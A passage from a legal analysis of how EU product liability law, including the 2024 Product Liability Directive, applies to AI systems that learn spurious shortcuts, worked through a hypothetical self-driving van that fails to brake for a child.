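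The driver's family could make a better argument from the blood case. Doctors knew what non-A, non-B hepatitis did before they knew which virus caused it, and the authorities could not escape liability by showing that nobody had identified the virus. The family could argue that the carmaker likewise should not escape liability merely because nobody had identified the jolt, if it knew that networks trained on crash tests might fail on the road.

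Parziale (2025), *AI-powered Medical Devices and the Development Risk Defense*, warns against confusing a defect, which is a lack of safety, with its cause, and this distinction also helps the family. Here the defect is that the airbag fires too late, and the jolt only explains why. The carmaker must therefore prove that nobody could have discovered the late firing, which is much harder than proving that nobody could have guessed the cue. If it had run the software on sensor recordings from real road crashes, it would have seen the airbag fire late without knowing anything about cables.

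The most sensible test is therefore whether a method accessible at the time would have exposed the dangerous behaviour. The carmaker's defence would fail in this example. It might succeed if the network failed only after its sensors had aged in a way nobody had yet observed. This test is more generous to makers than Burton's reasoning, under which a known type of danger defeats the defence even if no test can find it. It leaves the defence some use, and the maker still bears the burden of proof.

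If courts required knowledge of the particular cue, they would also give makers a reason not to look for it. Parziale worries that a maker may avoid studying its product so that the defect remains undiscoverable. Since the standard is objective, a maker gains nothing by ignoring what others have published. But outsiders often cannot examine a private network, so the maker may be the only one able to find the cue.

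### From one infected bag to every copy of the software

Burton's reasoning does not fully apply to software, because most bags of blood were safe, whereas every copy of a controller contains the same shortcut. The maker could argue that the blood ruling stops producers from knowingly selling a batch in which some units are bad. When a design fails for the first time, the maker has not knowingly sold a bad product. Burton thought that an undiscoverable problem might be more common in a standard product, one that performs as the maker intended, than in an occasional faulty one.

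However, the English judge did not limit his reading of the defence to faulty units. He said it made no difference whether American lawyers would call the infected blood a manufacturing defect or a design defect. The German airbag case did concern a shared design, and the court there also asked about the general risk, so the two judgments support each other on this point.

A shared design also makes the defence harder to justify in practice. A software maker can test one copy millions of times before sale, and the results apply to every identical copy, whereas testing one bag of blood told a blood service nothing about the next. The maker therefore cannot argue that it was unable to find the bad unit, so the dispute is only about which tests it should have known to run.

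One could also compare each newly trained network to a bag of blood, since only some networks trained from the same design may rely on a dangerous cue. A maker that knows this but cannot tell which networks are bad is in much the same position as the blood authorities. The comparison is weak in one respect, because doctors had a rough idea of how much blood was infected, while a maker may have no idea how often its training produces a dangerous network.

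Burton and the Bundesgerichtshof disagree about what makes a shared design defective. Burton thought that a court should ignore whether the maker could have avoided the danger and how much that would have cost. It should compare the product with others on the market and ask what safety the public was entitled to expect. The German court treats feasibility and cost as central. Under Burton's approach, the driver's family would not have to propose a better network, but that approach is not settled law even in England. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a hip implant that broke, another High Court judge held that avoidability can be relevant.

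Engineers' knowledge of shortcuts should not lower the safety a driver can expect of an airbag. Doctors knew about hepatitis in blood but patients did not, and Burton held that the doctors' knowledge did not lower what patients could expect. Burton also accepted that people may not be entitled to expect safety from a risk that is fully known and socially accepted. A carmaker that loses the defence because a risk was known might therefore argue that its product was not defective, since everyone knows AI makes mistakes. A vague warning would add little to this argument, since Parziale compares such warnings to a medicine leaflet stating that side effects may occur.

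### When shortcuts became discoverable

The general problem of shortcuts, its dangerous forms and the tests for it became known at different times, so there is no single date from which makers could have discovered shortcuts.

Researchers had published on the general problem well before 2018. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) showed that a program could often tell which well-known collection a picture came from, and that programs trained on one collection did worse on others. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. Their explanation method showed that the classifier had learned to recognise snow. Under Tesauro's standard, a court could use either paper as evidence that the general risk was foreseeable, but a carmaker would have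 learned little about braking from them.

The evidence became much more specific with the pneumonia study in 2018 and the brake-light example and ink-mark study in 2019. Each also supplied a test that a maker could adapt, which involved varying or removing the suspected cue.

A maker could still object that those tests require someone to suspect the cue. That objection became weaker after the 2019 chest-drain study, which used a method that needs no suspected cue. A maker that had never thought of chest drains could no longer say that there was no way to look for such a problem.

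In April 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning." They argued that these were symptoms of one underlying problem, which may be common to all learning systems, including animals and people. Psychologists, teachers and linguists already knew of related problems, but after this paper a maker would find it very difficult to describe a shortcut as a strange accident in one laboratory.

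Later tests, such as those in *CausalAgents* (2022) and the pedestrian-erasing experiment of 2026, were better suited to driving. A maker that sold a car in 2021 is not liable for failing to use a method first published in 2026, but it might have to explain why it did not try a simpler test of the same kind.

*All Agents Created Equal?* examines whether a defect is discoverable in a newer design of car, in which a single trained model does all the driving. Even if the cause of a defect is harder to find in this design, the maker can still place a dummy in the road and see whether the car stops.

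Under the 1985 Directive, the relevant date is when the maker put the particular product on the market, not when it designed the model. Suppose the maker sold one van with the brake-light shortcut in early 2018 and an identical van in late 2020. It could argue that when it sold the first van, published work had not yet connected shortcuts with a failure to brake. By the time it sold the second, the brake-light example had been in print for more than a year.

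## The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applied to one crash

Under the 1985 Directive, a maker's knowledge is assessed as of the day it put the product on the market. The 2024 Directive extends the assessment for as long as the maker can still update the product, and gives injured people several ways to win without fully proving their case. The crash of the delivery van that did not brake shows how these rules apply together.

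Suppose the maker sells a van to a delivery company in Berlin in January 2027 and can update the van's software from then on. On a dry day in September 2028, the van is travelling at 10 metres per second when a child steps out 20 metres ahead. The learned controller relies on the brake light on the van's own dashboard. The light is off, so the van doesn't brake and hits her.

### Dates and national laws

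The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The first published version set the date as after 9 December, but the old Directive covered only products sold before 9 December, so neither would have covered a van sold on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date to 8 December and appeared in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026.

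An identical van sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it crashes on the same day as the newer one. However, under recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as putting the modified product on the market at that moment. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them. A claimant could therefore argue, but not be sure of winning, that a major update in 2027 brought an older van under the new law.

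Member states must put the directive's rules into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed its act on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

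That delay would matter if the maker had sold the van in Vienna. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so an Austrian court would have to apply the country's 1988 act. It would interpret that act in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows, but it could hardly add presumptions missing from it. The child might then have a claim against the Austrian state for acting late. Austria could still avoid this by passing its draft act, which would apply retroactively to products sold after 8 December.

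### Software as a product, and what the child can claim

Article 4 lists software as a product, and under recital 13 this includes AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. So the American dispute over whether a skin classifier is a product or a service does not arise under the Directive. The recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or the mere source code of a program. A court would very probably treat the weights of the van's network as software once they are steering the van, even if the supplier argued that they are information because they are only a file of numbers.

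Under Article 6, the child can claim for her injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm. That covers her treatment and lost earnings, and her pain and suffering because German law compensates for it. If the van also crushed her bicycle and phone, the maker owes her for both, and for the cost of recovering any private photographs on the phone. Januschewsky points out that the old €500 deductible for property damage has gone.

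The delivery company cannot use the Directive to recover the cost of the damaged van or its lost business. Only natural persons can claim, and the Directive excludes damage to the defective product itself. It does not cap compensation, but it does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the judgment in *Benavides*.

### Was the van defective?

The public is surely entitled to expect a self-driving van to brake for a child in plain view 20 metres ahead. The Directive does not require the child, as claimant, to propose a better design for the network. German courts may still ask which designs were feasible, as the Bundesgerichtshof did in the airbag case.

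Under Article 7, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The van's network finished learning before sale, so this does not apply directly. But Recital 32 rests on the broader idea that people may expect makers to design software and its underlying algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. A maker that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It would be odd to hold a maker liable for a shortcut its van learned on the road but not for one it learned on the maker's own computers.

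Suppose the maker sends out an update in December 2028 that makes the vans brake for children. Under Article 7, the court cannot find the old version defective solely because a better one exists. A recall is one of the circumstances the court considers, but under recital 34 it does not create a presumption of defect. The child can still use both the update and a recall as evidence, though in an American federal court she could not use the update to prove the defect.

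The date as of which the court judges the van's safety may matter more. Article 7 lists the moment when a product left the maker's control as a relevant circumstance. According to the German government's bill and its official reasons, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the court looks at the time of the damage if the product never left the maker's control. The van would then have to meet the safety expectations of September 2028 rather than those of January 2027.

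This is hard to reconcile with the rule about better products. If nearly every van on sale in 2028 reacts to children stepping out from between parked cars, the public may by then be entitled to expect the same of older vans that their makers can update. The maker will answer that the newer vans are simply better. The Directive gives courts little help in deciding when an improvement has become the minimum the public is entitled to expect.

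The maker could not escape liability by warning the delivery company in the manual that the van can miss pedestrians. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Under the American tests, such a warning could lower consumers' expectations. Instructions still matter in Europe when they limit how people use the product. If the maker had sold the van only for motorways and the software refused to drive anywhere else, the van would never have encountered the child. An instruction that drivers foreseeably ignore would help the maker much less, since recital 31 also treats foreseeable lapses of concentration as part of normal use.

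A second victim may find it easier to prove a defect, because under recital 30 a court can find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital is mainly about products that people expect to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices. A self-driving van is arguably similar enough, and the reasoning suits software better than hardware because every copy of the software is identical.

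### The companies the child can sue

The child can sue the van's maker under Article 8, and also the company that supplied the network if the network was defective and made the van defective. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the van's design or the maker's instructions. This defence could well succeed here. If the maker chose a camera position that put the dashboard in the picture and told the supplier to train on those recordings, the supplier can argue that it built what the maker ordered. The defence would be much weaker if the supplier chose the recordings itself.

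If the maker is outside the EU, the child can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can sue a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. If she cannot identify any liable company in the EU, she can ask a dealer to name one or to name its own supplier. The dealer is liable if it does neither within one month of her request.

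The directive also covers manufacturers that never sell their vehicles. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and a product's first commercial use counts as putting it into service. A company like Waymo would therefore face strict liability for a taxi it put into service in Berlin after 8 December 2026.

The delivery company could become liable under the Directive by substantially modifying the van, though not merely by operating it. Suppose the company retrains the network on recordings from its own routes, without the maker's consent, and the retrained van hits a child. If the maker had not foreseen this change in its risk assessment and the change made the van more dangerous, the company counts as the manufacturer of the modified van. It can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the van that the modification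 did not affect. That would be easy if the modification were a bolted-on tow bar, but retraining can alter every weight in a network. The company would therefore have to show that the shortcut was in the network before retraining, probably by running the original version on the same scene.

If the maker had offered retraining as a feature and agreed to it, the modification would remain within the maker's control. Under Recital 18, however, a maker does not consent to something merely by leaving it technically possible.

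If the maker had built the van around a free network that volunteers published outside any business, the volunteers would not be liable under the Directive. Under recital 15, the maker would still be responsible for defects in the network.

In practice, a German victim would often begin with the vehicle's keeper, here the delivery company, which is strictly liable under German road traffic law whether or not the van is defective. The German government notes that this lets motor insurers continue to handle such claims and then seek the money from the maker. The child might be paid without anyone mentioning a brake light, and the dispute about the network would then be between the insurer and the maker. Article 5 allows an insurer that takes over her claim to bring it under the Directive, though a judge may be slower to accept that an insurer with its own engineers faces excessive difficulty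 in proving the claim.

### Getting the evidence

The child has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. On the German government's fairly generous reading, a claim is usually plausible if it is coherent and concrete indications give it some probability. A video of a van driving into a child without slowing down should easily suffice.

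She would ask for the camera recording, the version of the network that was driving, the maker's test results and its records of similar incidents. Under recital 42, the maker may have to create new documents by compiling or sorting what it has, such as a list of every case in which a van braked late for a pedestrian. The recital does not require new experiments, so she probably could not make the maker train a second network to see whether it would have stopped. The court can also order the maker to present complex material, such as a file of several billion numbers, in an understandable form.

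The maker can't refuse disclosure just because the material contains trade secrets, but the court can limit who sees it, much as Toyota's code stayed in a guarded room. Disclosure must also be necessary and proportionate, and the maker will argue that handing over its entire training set is neither. In Germany, she also has to file her suit first, so she takes on the risk of legal costs before she sees any of the material.

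The German government appears to expect little of this work to be difficult. Its cost estimate assumes about 1,000 cases with disclosure requests a year, each taking 40 minutes of company time, for a total annual cost to the economy of €26,000. Forty minutes may be a fair average if most cases concern simple products such as ladders and toasters, but not if they resemble Toyota's.

If the maker disobeys the order, the court presumes that the van was defective. The maker can rebut this, as it can every presumption in Article 10, but it would need to show that the van was safe, which it could hardly do without the evidence it withheld. The presumption covers only the defect, so the child would still have to establish causation.

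Article 9 does not require a maker to disclose an old network it has deleted, because the article covers only evidence at the maker's disposal. Recital 43 leaves further sanctions to national law.

### Is failing to brake an obvious malfunction?

The court also presumes a defect if the child shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. According to Recital 46, requiring proof of an undisputed defect would be needlessly burdensome, as when a glass bottle explodes.

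"Undisputed" is better read to mean that someone who knows nothing about the software could see from the event that something had gone wrong with the product. The maker would argue that the word rules out the presumption here because it disputes the defect. That cannot be the test, since any maker could then defeat the presumption by denying the defect.

A van can hit a person without being defective, whereas a bottle should never explode. At its speed, this van needs 10 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly. If the child had stepped out 6 metres ahead, no van with the same brakes could have avoided her, and an observer could not infer a defect from the collision. In this crash, she was 20 metres ahead in daylight and the van never slowed, which looks like an obvious malfunction. The case would be much weaker if the van had braked half a second late, because an observer would need an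 expert to say whether a good van would have done better.

The maker could object that the controller did not malfunction, because it did what it was trained to do. But an airbag that fires over a pothole because its designers set the trigger badly is also doing what it was designed to do. If claimants had to show that software departed from its own rules, they could almost never use this presumption for a design defect, and nothing in Article 10 limits it to manufacturing defects. However, no court has yet ruled on the point, and the exploding bottle is the classic manufacturing defect.

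Mark Geistfeld's complaint about a perfection tax is weaker here than under the American Restatement. The European presumption requires an obvious malfunction, and the maker can rebut it by proving, for example, that the child was hidden behind a parked lorry until the last moment, or that the delivery company had fitted a roof rack that covered the camera. The maker could not rebut it by showing how carefully it had trained the network, because strict liability does not depend on fault.

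To use this route, the child must show that the malfunction caused her injury. She can do so with the video and the braking distances, so nobody has to examine the network's internal workings.

### Breach of safety rules, and the delay to the AI Act

A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. Since July 2026, EU vehicle rules have required all new vans to have emergency braking that detects pedestrians. If the maker left this braking to the learned controller and the controller failed the official test, the court would presume a defect in the child's case.

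The child would find this presumption hard to use because the van probably passed the official tests, or the maker could not have sold it. Those tests use standard scenes, and a controller can handle a dummy crossing a test track and still miss a child between parked cars. The child would have to show that the van did not meet the legal requirement, not just that the requirement was too weak. The maker could then rebut the presumption by proving that the breach was unrelated to the lack of safety in this crash, for example if the van had failed only a night-time test.

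Under recital 46, a product also breaches safety rules if it lacks a legally required means of recording its operation. New vans need an event data recorder, so a van sold without one would trigger the presumption. But these recorders store data such as speed and braking, not camera images, so a van that complies can still lack the images an expert needs for a replay.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will eventually help claimants because it sets duties on training data, record-keeping and robustness for systems it classes as high-risk. A shortcut would be decent evidence that a developer had not examined its training data properly. However, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed those duties, so developers cannot yet breach them. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 gave December 2027 as the latest start for stand-alone systems and August 2028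 for AI built into regulated products.

The delay hardly affects the van. The AI Act leaves the requirements for AI in road vehicles mostly to the vehicle approval rules, so its high-risk duties would not have applied to the van directly. The delay could hurt a patient whose illness a medical system misses, because that patient loses one possible presumption for now. The existing rules on medical devices still apply, and a breach of them still counts in the patient's favour. The AI Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless the developer later makes significant changes to their design. A delay of a year or two can therefore keep some systems outside this presumption for much longer.

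### When proof is excessively difficult

Even if the court does not regard the failure to brake as an obvious malfunction, Article 10(4) requires it to presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold. The child must show that what she wants presumed is likely, and she must face excessive difficulties in proving it despite the maker's disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity.

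Recital 48 closely fits the claimant's case. Its signs of complexity include machine learning and a causal link that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove it or explain the system's characteristics or how they make proof harder. This relieves her only of proving the first condition. She still has to show that the van was likely to be defective, and its use of AI does not show that.

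To show likelihood, she might use the video, reports of other vans that failed to brake, and published studies of similar controllers such as Alpamayo-1.5. She could present all of this without having identified the brake light as the spurious cue.

If the maker has disclosed everything, it can argue that proof is not excessively difficult, because an expert can replay the recording with the dashboard light on and off. This argument has some merit, and will have more as such methods become routine. But it is risky for the maker, because the child can then run the test herself and may obtain ordinary proof, in which case she no longer needs the presumption. If the replay does not work, perhaps because the van stored too few images, then proof is in fact excessively difficult.

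A claimant who has the files but cannot pay anyone to run them is most at risk. Article 10(4) mentions complexity "in particular," so other difficulties may also count, but neither the article nor the recital mentions cost. A court could reasonably hold that a test is excessively difficult for a family if it costs more than the claim is worth. Without such a ruling, a maker could weaken the presumption by handing over a large amount of material.

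The maker may also contest the likelihood, for instance by showing that worn brake pads explain the crash. The German government's bill treats Article 10(4) as a lower standard of proof and not strictly as a presumption. Under a lower standard, the maker may only have to make the defect look unlikely, whereas a true presumption requires it to prove that there was no defect. The Directive uses the word "presume," so the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether the German version is faithful to it.

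### From the defect to the injury

The presumption in Article 10(3) may be the most useful one for people harmed when a system relies on a shortcut. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. A van that fails to brake for pedestrians typically injures pedestrians, so the presumption applies to the child's case. The maker then has to prove that a van without the defect would also have hit her.

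The simulations from the Toyota discussion, in which an expert simulated the crash 1,000 times with a safer controller, show how much difference this makes. The table gives estimates of how the child would fare on causation under four standards, assuming she has established the defect. An ordinary German court has to be convinced of a fact, which takes considerably more than a probability just above half.

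| Runs in which the safer van stops | American civil standard | Ordinary German standard | Article 10(4) | Article 10(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | Loses | Loses | Loses | Probably loses |
| 450 of 1,000 | Loses | Loses | Probably loses | Probably wins |
| 620 of 1,000 | Wins | Probably loses | Probably wins | Wins |

In the middle row, the safer van would have hit her in 55 percent of the runs, so she would lose in an American court. A German court applying Article 10(3) would presume that the defect caused her injury unless the maker disproved it. She would probably win there on the same evidence, because 55 percent is far too low to convince a judge that the maker had done so.

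The Directive does not define "likely", so treating it as more than half is a guess, and judges do not decide by percentages alone. It is also unclear whether a defect the court has only presumed counts as "established" for Article 10(3). If it does, a maker that refuses disclosure could lose on both defect and causation. The more cautious reading is that the claimant must prove the defect in the ordinary way before relying on that article's presumption of causation.

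### The defences that remain

A maker is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the maker's control, including updates, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. The maker therefore could not use the defence if the van left the factory with a sound controller and a 2028 update within the maker's control introduced the shortcut. Recital 50 extends this to machine-learning algorithms, so the maker also could not use the defence for a shortcut the van learned after the sale.

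Recital 51 would free a maker from liability for a missing security update that the owner failed to install. It would not protect the maker here, even if the delivery company had ignored a repair the maker sent out, because the van had the shortcut from the day of sale. For the same reason, the maker could not use the defence for later defects. The delivery company's negligence would matter when the two businesses divided the cost between themselves.

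The development-risk defence remains in Article 11(1)(e), but it is now much narrower for products that makers can update. The maker must prove that the defect was undiscoverable when it sold the van or while it controlled the van. The "or" is unfortunate because a maker could read it as a choice between the two. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the German government treats the end of that period as decisive. It adds that makers will have to follow scientific progress and correct defects that become discoverable later.

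The date makes no difference for a dashboard brake light, because that example was published in 2019. It would matter if the van had relied on a faint pattern of sensor noise and researchers had first published a test for such patterns in March 2028. Under the old law, the maker could have based its defence on what was known in January 2027. Under the new law, the defence fails for a crash in September 2028. Read literally, the article would also rule out the defence for a crash the day after publication, because the test is whether the defect was discoverable, not whether the maker had had time to repair it. That seems harsh, though it fits a system of liability without fault.

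Control lasts for as long as the maker is able to supply updates. This gives makers a bad incentive to switch off updates early, for example after two years, to try to avoid liability for defects that only later research makes discoverable. A maker that did this would still be liable for defects that were discoverable before then, and other vehicle rules may not let it abandon the software so early.

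Countries can go further and remove the defence. Article 18 lets them keep existing exceptions to it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, so Finland and Luxembourg can continue without the defence. Germany's bill keeps only its exception for genetically modified organisms, so the van's maker could still plead the defence there. Countries can also create new exceptions for specific categories of products where the public interest justifies it. A country worried about driverless vehicles could add one for them, after giving the Commission up to six months to comment.

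Complying with the law is a defence only if complying caused the defect. Official approval of the van would not provide this defence, because no rule required the maker to train a network that relied on the van's own brake light.

The child must also bring her claim within three years of when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the maker sold the van, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The ten-year period restarts after a substantial modification but not after an ordinary update.

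### Dividing the bill

If the court holds both the maker and the network's supplier liable, the child can recover all her losses from either of them. If those losses come to €2 million and the supplier is bankrupt, the maker pays the full amount and has nobody to recover it from. If the supplier is solvent, the maker can seek a share from it under national law, unless the maker has waived that right. Article 12 expressly allows such waivers in favour of small software companies, though the German government thinks German businesses could already agree to them.

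Article 13 departs further from the American cases. If a third party, such as a careless supervisor in the van or a hacker, also contributed to the crash, that does not reduce the maker's liability to the child. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. Under the Directive, the victims could have collected the full amount from Tesla, which would then have had to pursue the driver for the rest. A European court would probably have valued their losses far lower, however.

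Only fault on the injured person's side can reduce the claim. An adult who ran into the road while looking at a phone could lose some of the compensation or, in an extreme case, all of it. Walter Huang, who was using the car, would have faced the same reduction. German law does not generally hold children under ten responsible for their part in accidents with motor vehicles, so a young child would keep her full claim.

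The maker might then blame a parent who let go of her hand. Under Article 13, an injured person's claim can be reduced for the fault of people she is responsible for, but a child is not responsible for her parents, so they appear to be third parties. However, the German government refers to existing rules that sometimes attribute a legal representative's fault to the child. If a German court used those rules to reduce her claim for the crash itself, the reduction would be hard to reconcile with the Directive.

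### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The 2024 Directive does not cover claims that a company carelessly used a system that was not defective. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In autumn 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to revive it.

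A revival would do little for the child in Berlin, who has strict claims against both the maker and the van's keeper. It would matter more to a patient whose hospital used software that put an urgent scan at the back of the queue. The patient can sue the software's maker under the 2024 Directive if the software was defective. But if the hospital set it up badly, the patient has to prove the hospital's negligence under national law, without the presumptions in Article 10. The same applies to people who suffer purely financial losses or discrimination by an AI system, because recital 24 leaves both kinds of harm to other laws.

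The argument against reviving the proposal is that it would have required the claimant to prove fault, which is often the hardest part. If a hospital followed the vendor's instructions, it may not have been careless, and a presumption about causation would not help the patient.
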